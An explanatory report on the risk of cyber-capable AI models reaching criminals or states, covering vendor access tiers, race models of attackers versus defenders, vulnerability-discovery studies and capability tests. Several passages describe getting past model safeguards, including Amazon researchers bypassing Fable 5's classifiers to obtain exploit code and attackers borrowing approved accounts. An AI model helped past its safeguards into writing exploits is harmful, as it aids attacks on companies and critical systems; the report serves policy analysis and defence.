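# The risk if cyber-capable AI models reach criminal groups or states

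## What these models do and who might misuse them

Cyber-capable AI models are general AI models that can find security flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. This ability comes with programming skill, so the same model can write a company's code, repair it or break into it. Since April 2026, the strongest models have done this work better than all but the best human specialists. The models' developers, chiefly the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI, give the least restricted versions only to users they have vetted. The developers fear that criminal groups or hostile states will get hold of such a model and use it to attack companies or critical systems (the computers on which power, water, health care and payments depend).

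Even if attackers could do great harm with such a model, a head start for defenders (the time during which they have a level of AI capability and attackers do not) would not necessarily reduce that harm much. If software makers can use a model for a year before criminals do, they may fix much of what the criminals would have found, or they may end the year with a long list of flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

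### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is the vendor's fix for a vulnerability, and it protects a system only once someone installs it.

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system that runs firewalls and is known for tight security. The flaw let anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Anthropic told the maintainers, who wrote a fix. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the fix through the project's public records. It dates from 25 March 2026 and sits among lines of code about 27 years old. Anthropic announced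 the discovery on 7 April, 13 days after the fix, which operators had to install themselves.

For most of those 27 years, an attacker who found the flaw could have exploited it, because there was no patch. Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day when attackers exploit it before the vendor has a fix. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), uses the term more broadly for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

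A flaw remains dangerous after its finder reports it. Until the patch is ready, an attacker can find the same flaw independently or steal the report. How long this lasts depends on the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and AI has given them many more reports to read. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, as spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Meanwhile, finders accumulate flaws they cannot yet disclose, and a long list of these would be worth stealing. For many of its early discoveries, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company had more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system awaiting disclosure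 and repair in August 2026.

Attackers can also learn from a patch, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. OpenBSD described the change in one sentence of its public notice and listed it as a reliability fix, so busy administrators had little reason to hurry, even though skilled attackers could study the corrected lines.

Once a flaw is publicly disclosed, it is called a known flaw, or n-day. A fix is usually available, but the flaw remains open wherever nobody has installed the fix. Most disclosed flaws receive a CVE, a public identifier used to count and track them. For example, CVE-2026-15903 is a flaw in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. An OpenAI model found it, and OpenAI's researchers confirmed it and reported it to Google, which fixed it. CVE counts leave out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret.

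Attackers often need more than one flaw. An attacker who used the Chrome flaw would generally have needed a second one to get past the browser's inner protections, and OpenAI's model found that as well. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whom Willison also quotes, said that Mythos Preview could combine three, four or sometimes five vulnerabilities, each of little use alone, into one serious attack. Building such chains used to take rare expertise. Patching any one of the vulnerabilities can break the whole chain, which helps defenders.

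### What changed in April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it declined to release the model to the public. The company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

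Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the programme Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners were to find and fix flaws before anyone else had a model as good. Willison thought the caution was justified, though he remarked that calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. He tracked down the OpenBSD fix and found it where Anthropic had said it would be.

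OpenAI soon followed with broader access. In February it had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* recounts. On 14 April it added stricter levels of vetting and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for those who passed the highest level. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much smaller group of users. Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public with safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans a developer uses to limit harmful use of its model.

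OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how safeguards change what a model will do. The company requested an exploit for a flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The flaw had been public since December 2025. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit for a test set-up but would not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is available to a smaller group, also prepared the live test. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The public model therefore already had most of the ability, and an attacker could gain access to it by using prompts to get around the refusals or by borrowing an approved account, without needing to steal anything else.

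### The June split and the US government's order

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and health care. The company expected that within 6 to 12 months many other developers would have Mythos-class models, meaning models with at least the cyber ability of Mythos Preview. It warned that some might release them without safeguards, and said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

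On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block hazardous security work. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets slightly past them still yields only harmless help.

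On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

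Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that argument because it wanted to put the model back on sale. Still, outsiders had found a way around part of the safeguards within three days of release. Anthropic thinks no model can be made completely resistant to such bypasses, and says it aims to make the serious ones rare and expensive.

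The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, Fortune (2026) reported. By then, Anthropic had added a classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. OpenAI came under pressure too and was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

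### Who can use what in December 2026

A model named Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability in tests in the summer, and the company delayed it (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, with stronger safeguards. At launch it would review code for security but not create exploits (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). OpenAI released a specialised model for vetted users on 5 November (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*) and put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

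Anthropic's current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November and are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Google, a Glasswing partner from the start, has Gemini 4. The comparison that accompanies Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* puts a Gemini 4 model eight to nine points behind Fable 5.2 on two programming benchmarks but gives no hacking score for it, so it is harder to judge how close it comes to the Mythos class.

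Anthropic and OpenAI now sort security users into tiers. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Anthropic's rules, revised on 6 October, are in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, exploit development |
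| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, testing patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced flaw research, exploit validation, security testing |

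In August, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced attack work under ordinary public safeguards. It complied with 2% under Daybreak Blue, where OpenAI had removed the outer filters and only the model's own training to refuse remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Daybreak Red model, complied with 95%.

Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models considerably since April. Every access tier now includes them, and an independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a passport and, if asked, a live photograph, and may get an answer in two days. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and by default it keeps records of use so that it can look for abuse. Because an identity check reveals much less about a person's intentions than about who they are, Anthropic has also built a route that avoids direct access. *Bringing the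 cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the model runs inside a finished security product, where customers receive a suggested patch or a warning but cannot send the model their own requests.

### Who might misuse them

Ransomware groups scramble a victim's files and demand money to restore them. In many of these groups, a core team maintains the malicious software and handles payments, while independent criminals called affiliates break into victims' systems and take a share of the ransom. Affiliates vary a lot in skill, and many buy stolen passwords instead of looking for software flaws. They need a steady supply of victims who can pay, and they can reach enough of them through known flaws that haven't been patched.

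Data extortionists steal files and threaten to publish them, instead of encrypting them. A single zero-day in a product that thousands of firms use can supply such a group with victims for months. In 2023 the group Clop used one in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data from a very large number of organisations at once.

Hacktivists attack for a political cause and for attention. They usually have little money and modest skills, and they tend to knock websites offline or deface them. It would be worrying if they got a much better tool, because they don't want a ransom and so have no reason to leave victims able to recover.

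State intelligence agencies and military units spy, steal technology and prepare sabotage, and North Korea's also steal money. They have salaried experts, time, and budgets for buying or developing zero-days. Anthropic's April announcement names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as states whose attacks have threatened infrastructure. Some states also pay private contractors to hack for them. Documents leaked in 2024 from one contractor, the Chinese company i-Soon, showed that it competed for government contracts and sold what it had stolen. All these groups overlap, since some contractors commit crimes on the side and some state agencies and military units operate under hacktivist names.

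Price would stop few criminal groups or states from using these models. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) for Mythos Preview in April, and Mythos 5.2 starts at $8. The main barrier for a criminal is therefore getting an account on which the model will do what they ask.

### Who counts as a well-intentioned holder

The case for a head start assumes that whoever has the model first will use it well. The useful test is how a holder behaves. A well-intentioned one reports the flaws it finds, or fixes them if the software is its own. A bank that scans and patches its systems meets this test, but a security firm that sells unreported flaws to the highest bidder does not, whatever country it is in.

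Governments only partly fit the definition. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw in common software is useful for both jobs. The United States has a formal procedure, published by the White House in 2017, for deciding whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it for its own use. Anthropic has reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. An agency with a Mythos-class model might report most of the flaws it finds or only a few, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. Flaws it keeps secret stay unpatched, so anyone else who finds them can use them too.

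## What theory predicts about who gains

A secret flaw does harm if an attacker finds it before the vendor fixes it, so attackers and defenders are in a separate race for each flaw. Nobody has measured how fast each side works well enough to forecast the number of attacks, but even a simple model of the race shows how a head start can help and where it stops helping.

### The race for a single flaw

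Suppose defenders find a particular flaw at a rate of d per month, and attackers find it at a rate of a per month. Both rates are constant, so a long search without success doesn't make success next month any more likely. Defenders start searching T months before attackers. After defenders find the flaw, the vendor takes L months to publish a fix. Attackers win if they find the flaw before the fix is published.

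Take a head start at least as long as the repair time. If defenders find the flaw in their first T − L months, the fix is out before attackers have begun. The chance that they don't is e^(−d(T−L)). From then on neither side has any advantage except speed, and attackers win a/(a+d) of the time. Their overall chance is:

e^(−d(T−L)) × a/(a+d)

If the head start is shorter than the repair time, attackers have L − T months in which nothing the defenders do can stop them. (T is negative if attackers start first.) Defenders win only if attackers find nothing in that period and defenders then turn out to be quicker. The attackers' chance is:

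1 − e^(−a(L−T)) × d/(a+d)

The table uses L = 3 and invented rates of a = d = 0.3, which give each side about a 26% chance of finding the flaw in any one month.

| Start | Attackers find the flaw before the fix is out | A given installation is exposed, if a fifth never install the fix | Attackers find the flaw before the fix is out, if both sides need exactly the same search time |
|---|---|---|---|
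| Attackers four months ahead | 94% | 95% | 100% |
| Simultaneous | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Defenders four months ahead | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| Defenders seven months ahead | 15% | 32% | 0% |

If both sides start at the same time and search equally well, attackers win four times out of five, because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders must still publish a fix. A four-month head start for defenders cuts the attackers' chance to 37%. The formulas depend only on the difference between the time needed to publish a fix and the length of the head start, so publishing fixes two months sooner has the same effect as adding two months to the head start.

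The third column assumes that a fifth of installations never get the fix, the rest get it at once, and attackers build an exploit from every patch. If defenders have a four-month head start, attackers can exploit every installation in 37% of cases and only the unpatched fifth in the other 63%. An installation is therefore exposed about half the time. A longer head start can't reduce that below 20%, because a fifth of installations are never patched.

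The last column shows the extreme case, in which both sides use the same AI model in the same way and so take equally long to find any given flaw. Attackers then find every flaw T months after defenders do, so the head start protects everything if it is longer than the repair time and nothing if it is shorter. Real searches will fall between the second column and the last, but the more alike the two sides' tools are, the more the outcome depends on whether vendors can finish their repairs before the head start ends.

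Faster searching has a similar effect. If both sides search twice as fast, the attackers' chance rises from 80% to 92% when both sides start at the same time, but falls from 37% to 27% when defenders have a four-month head start. So better AI models favour attackers when both sides get them at the same time, and defenders when defenders get them early enough to finish the repairs.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, reached the same conclusion with a more detailed version of the race. In their game, defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success set by the AI model it uses. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Claude Mythos Preview,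 the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the game's scale and the defenders' losses barely changed. When defenders got Mythos Preview before attackers did, the frequency was 0.27 again. The best head start was 24 weeks.

The 168-day figure should not guide policy. Landolt and colleagues took their success rates from five simulated experts, all run on the AI model GPT-5.1. These read benchmark results and estimated how often each step would succeed. The best length also depends on what it costs a developer to delay release, and the researchers chose that cost. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best length halved to 84 days. They also assumed that the developer could keep the model from attackers for as long as it liked, with no theft or leak. Their sensitivity analysis is more useful. It showed that the outcome depended most on how well defenders write and test patches,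 and much less on how well attackers reverse-engineer them.

Attackers may also decide not to search for flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses the same kind of constant-rate search, and its attacker sees how much the defender has invested before deciding how hard to look. If the defender will probably find the flaw first, or repair the damage quickly, searching may not be worthwhile. This deters criminals who work for profit more than it deters an intelligence service with one particular target.

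### How often two parties find the same flaw

Before AI could do this work, people found any particular flaw far more slowly than in the example above. The best evidence comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It examined records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock over 90 days, about 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw behind it became public.

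A yearly figure of 5.7% is about half a percent a month. If both sides searched that slowly, as they did when only people did the searching, a four-month head start would reduce the attackers' chance only from 51% to 50%. The case for early access therefore depends on AI having made searches much faster.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. They examined over 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Ozment's 2005 estimate, based on Microsoft's security bulletins, was just under 8%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other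 after it had been there for three years.

Neither of the two 2017 studies directly measured the overlap that matters for the race, between the flaws found by criminals or spies and those found by vendors. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret stock of flaws with public disclosures, so they could not detect when another secretive group held the same flaw. Herr and colleagues compared people who all report to the same vendor, and who may use similar tools and chase the same rewards.

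AI probably increases the overlap. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models weaker than the best available on 95 flaws that AI systems had originally discovered. Together, the models found 84 of them again over forty runs, and the best single model found 65 in four runs. These rates are far above any of the older figures, but the test favors AI because it included only flaws that AI had already found.

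In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models search 20 software projects for ordinary programming mistakes, then compared the results with the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. No model found more than 21% of those bugs, but most of what the models reported was real, and different models found similar kinds of bugs. Repeated runs of one model typically overlapped six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. If the same is true of security flaws, maintainers who carry on as before will leave open many of the flaws that an attacker's AI finds, and would have to run such a model themselves to close them.

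However, the same model can find different flaws each time it scans the same code. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran each model five times on the same code. When a model found a flaw that Snyk's own scanner had also flagged, it usually found it in all five runs. Of the models' other findings, some of which may have been false alarms, nearly half appeared in only one run and 14% appeared in all five. A defender who scans once will therefore miss flaws that an attacker with the same model and a larger budget may find. Using different models also helps. In *HoF-Bench*, running four different models once each found slightly more flaws than running the best model four times.

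### What happens as both sides search harder

The race concerns one flaw, but software contains many, and defenders may eventually find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to the number of zero-days when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. In their simplest case a system has N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D each equal the number of flaws that side can expect to find, up to N, and the two sides search at random and independently. The attacker can use only those flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is:

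min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose a piece of software has ten flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find two, the attacker can expect to hold 1.6 zero-days. That figure rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten each. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws, but eventually helps defenders, because they have missed few flaws.

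In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely know about the particular flaws defenders find, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds at low levels of effort but expect it to change as searching improves. They also found that defenders benefit when the two sides find more of the same flaws.

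Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out repair time. It counts a flaw that both sides have found as harmless, as though the fix reached every machine at once. In the race above, when both sides start together and find every flaw at the same speed, attackers win every time because the vendor still needs three months for the repair. Finding the same flaws as attackers therefore helps only if repair is fast or defenders get a head start.

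They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the supply can run out. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) disputes the second assumption, arguing that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find. Specialists have long disagreed about how many there are. The paper quotes the security writer Dan Geer, who believed flaws were scarce enough for someone to buy up the whole market, and Bruce Schneier, who called them plentiful but unevenly spread.

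The data modestly support the idea that flaws can be depleted. Ozment found that people reported flaws in OpenBSD's old code less often over time, although his later work with more data showed a slower decline. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) concluded from Chromium and Firefox records that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. Still, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The rate of discovery may fall only because people have found most of the flaws their current methods can reach, and it can rise again when a new method appears.

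Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that it is probably less useful to ask which side the balance favours than how AI will shift it. Most of the main predictions about Mythos-class models are about how the balance will shift. Some of them can be true together because they concern different defenders or periods.

### Prediction: defenders gain after a dangerous transition

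Anthropic took this view in a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, describing an interim period that brings new risks because people find flaws rapidly but patch them slowly. It expects that developers will later use Mythos-class models to catch mistakes before they release their code, that important software will be much harder to attack, and that hacking will be far less common. On this forecast, the world is now on the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where more searching helps attackers, and is moving towards the part where it helps defenders. Anthropic sells these models and so has an interest in the optimistic half of the forecast, but it also openly says that progress is now limited by checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than by finding them.

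Supporters of this view often point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd or broken inputs and record what makes it crash. Attackers could use fuzzers as easily as defenders could, but large software makers now run them continuously on their own code. Google uses a system called ClusterFuzz for this, and members of the Chrome security team told Herr and colleagues that its purpose is to find flaws before malicious actors do.

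The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only reports a crash. Someone must then work out whether the crash is exploitable and write the exploit. In Ablon and Bogart's records, this second step took a specialist a median of 22 days. Mythos-class models do both steps, so an attacker gains much more from them than from a fuzzer. Defenders gain more too, since the models can also draft the fix, but the models can't ensure that a hospital installs it.

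Fixes may also fail or cause new problems. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on flaws that had never been public. The models scored better at repair than at attack in two of five software environments and worse in the other three. In 92 of 524 tests in which a defence had stopped the original exploit, a different exploit got through. A security specialist writes on the Shostack + Friends Blog that any change to code may introduce a new problem, and that fixing flaws has not sped up the way finding them has.

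If the prediction is right, each new generation of models should find fewer serious flaws in code that earlier generations have already searched, and attackers should have fewer zero-days in those products. The prediction would be doubtful if every new model found as many flaws as the last, or if programmers using AI added flaws faster than anyone removed them. A count of discoveries is not enough to test it, because the count rises both when software is getting safer and when searchers are getting better. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, suggests looking for reductions in threats, vulnerability and actual damage across the whole field. It thinks defenders may have begun to gain, especially in software security.

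### Prediction: attackers gain wherever patching is slow

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think most of this debate concerns the wrong companies. A firm like Google can search its own code and ship a fix within days. They call most other firms "trailing-edge organizations", meaning they have old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such firms have stayed fairly safe mainly because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all.

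Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection in two ways. It makes each additional attack cheaper, so criminals can profit from victims who weren't worth the trouble before. It also shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first working exploit. One of them had already exploited several serious known flaws within hours, using only a 2024 model (Claude Sonnet 3.5), the public CVE description and the project's change history. At that speed, a firm that matches today's best patching practice may still be too slow.

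The main example is the credit agency Equifax. On 6 March 2017, the makers of a web toolkit that Equifax used announced a serious flaw. The US government alerted the company, and staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans during the 76 days they went unnoticed. Years earlier, internal auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep a proper list of its software. Equifax had a security department and a budget, which suggests that patching failures go well beyond small firms.

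As the third column of the table above shows, some installations remain open however long the head start lasts. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which models unpatched flaws as a queue waiting for repair, suggests the problem may be worse. In its model, the more attackers are already using a flaw, the more new attackers it attracts. The few flaws that wait unusually long can then draw so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw grows without limit. A short average patching time would then be little reassurance, because the flaws patched slowest would cause most of the damage.

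Murphy and Stone are also optimistic about the long run. They expect AI review of new code to shift the balance towards defence eventually, and think that defenders will get much better at spotting intruders on their networks. But most of the code now in use was written before AI review was available, and modernising a large company's systems takes years. They wrote in August 2025, before any Mythos-class model, and did not consider an early-access programme. Such a programme would help the trailing-edge firms they describe only indirectly, by improving the software that those firms are late to install.

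The prediction would gain support if attackers exploited newly disclosed flaws sooner while firms installed fixes no faster, and if smaller and slower organisations made up a growing share of victims. It would lose support if losses at organisations that are slow to install fixes stayed in line with losses elsewhere. That could happen if more software updated itself, or if more firms moved to cloud services where the provider installs the fixes.

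### Prediction: the new models change little

Some evidence suggests that attackers will not do much more than they do now, either because their tools are already adequate or because something other than tools limits them. Some of the researchers who produced this evidence draw the opposite conclusion.

The argument that attackers already have adequate tools goes back at least to Ablon and Bogart, who wrote in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. If so, a Mythos-class model saves a state agency some money and time but gives it few new capabilities. More recent work suggests that cheaper AI models can do much of the same work. Three inexpensive models in *HoF-Bench* found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) replaces one leading model with a swarm of smaller, weaker ones that search together. The *Shostack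 + Friends Blog* suggests that Anthropic's results may owe as much to the money spent on running the model as to the model itself. If cheap models are good enough, restricting the leading ones looks less useful, but everyone already faces the danger.

Other obstacles may matter more than finding flaws. An intruder usually has to get past several layers of protection, such as passwords, limited permissions and systems that watch for odd behaviour. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how well layers hold up against very large numbers of attacks. If each of n layers fails with probability p, and N attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one break-in is:

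1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If a defense has ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about 0.1%. If attackers make a million times as many attempts, adding about 16 equally weak layers brings the risk back to the same level. Lohn found much the same for attackers who learn from each failure, provided defenders have some chance of noticing each attempt and then repair what the attacker broke.

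This holds only if the layers fail independently, and a serious flaw can defeat several at once. Full control of an operating system, for example, may let an intruder switch off the monitoring and read the stored passwords. Sixteen extra layers would also be hard for a small business to add. Lohn offers the calculation as a starting point for debate and does not claim it settles whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

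Murphy and Stone also say that a shortage of skilled people, not of vulnerable targets, has kept the number of attacks down, and they conclude that attacks will increase because AI can supply the labour. How much the new models change therefore depends on which tasks still need people. AI can already do much of the technical work. It is less clear how much it helps with negotiating a ransom or laundering the payment, and a criminal group short of time for those tasks will not collect much more money just because it can break into more companies.

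Evidence for this prediction would have to show that victim numbers and losses stayed on their earlier trend for some time after attackers were known to have comparable models, and that investigators still traced most break-ins to stolen passwords and old flaws. A quiet period before attackers have the models would not test the prediction. Evidence against the prediction would include criminal groups that had never used zero-days starting to use them regularly, or small groups attacking many more victims per member than before.

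### Prediction: restricted access leaves most defenders worse off

Landolt and colleagues' game has a single defender, who either has the new AI model or doesn't. In practice, a few hundred organisations got Mythos Preview early while everyone else waited. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic had left out. The excluded firms' flaws are presumably no harder for attackers to find. The paper warns that if developers keep releasing such models first to selected firms in selected countries, a country's security will depend partly on its access to them.

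An organisation excluded from a restricted release can be worse off than the favoured firms but little worse off than under a general release. Suppose that while it waits for the new model it has only weaker tools, and finds a given flaw at a rate of 0.05 a month, a sixth of the earlier speed. If attackers also have to wait four months for the model, they win the race 82% of the time, about the same as the 80% they would manage if everyone had received it together. But if attackers get the model on the first day, by theft or by borrowing someone's account, while the organisation is still waiting, they win 94% of the time. With these invented numbers, restriction does excluded organisations little harm if it also keeps attackers out, but considerable harm if it doesn't.

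Excluded organisations also benefit from other people's access. When Microsoft or the Linux maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the patch is safer. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* describes a further benefit from researchers who turned to other code instead of searching the favoured firms' code. Neither effect does much to protect software that a company wrote for itself, or a small supplier's product that nobody outside has reason to examine.

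In April 2026 the complaint about exclusion applied to nearly everyone. Now that Anthropic has widened access, it applies mainly to those who fail the checks, live in an ineligible country or lack the staff to use such a model. The last group would gain little from a general release either. Much also depends on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If they are only slightly behind the restricted models, excluded defenders can use them, but so can attackers, and the head start is short for everybody.

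The clearest support for this prediction would be a rise in attacks that exploit flaws a Mythos-class model finds easily, affecting software whose makers had no early access but not similar products from Glasswing partners. The restrictions would have done little harm to excluded organisations if they could find most of the same flaws with public models, or if they suffered no more than the partners did once attackers gained similar capabilities.

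## What controlled tests show

The predictions above depend partly on how much of an attack a model can carry out on its own, and on how many months pass before a model that anyone can download does equally well. Researchers can measure both, and most of the public evidence comes from three kinds of test.

Capture-the-flag challenges are short hacking tasks in which the model has to find a weakness in a small system and use it to get a hidden piece of secret text (the flag). Each task tests a narrow skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Testers can run many of them cheaply, which makes them useful for tracking progress over several years.

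In exploit-writing tests, researchers give a model a vulnerable copy of a real program and information about a real flaw in it, and the model has to write a working attack. These tests measure how well the model can exploit a known flaw, and leave out most of the work of finding one.

Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks. An AI model usually starts with access to the network and has to move from machine to machine until it controls the whole system. Ranges test whether the model can sustain an attack through dozens of steps and many setbacks.

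Researchers usually switch off the developer's outer safeguards when testing closed models, so the scores measure what a model can do without them. An ordinary customer would get much less help from the model.

### Short hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The hardest, expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years in the field. According to AISI, the best models progressed from solving apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to solving their first expert-level task in 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any of these tasks a year earlier.

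AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the model's score on expert tasks as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The two models were about equal on these tasks. Mythos Preview's earlier score of 73% was higher because it came from a different set of tasks, so it should not be compared with GPT-5.5's 71.4%.

AISI also measures a model's ability by the longest task it can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability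 advancing?* Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

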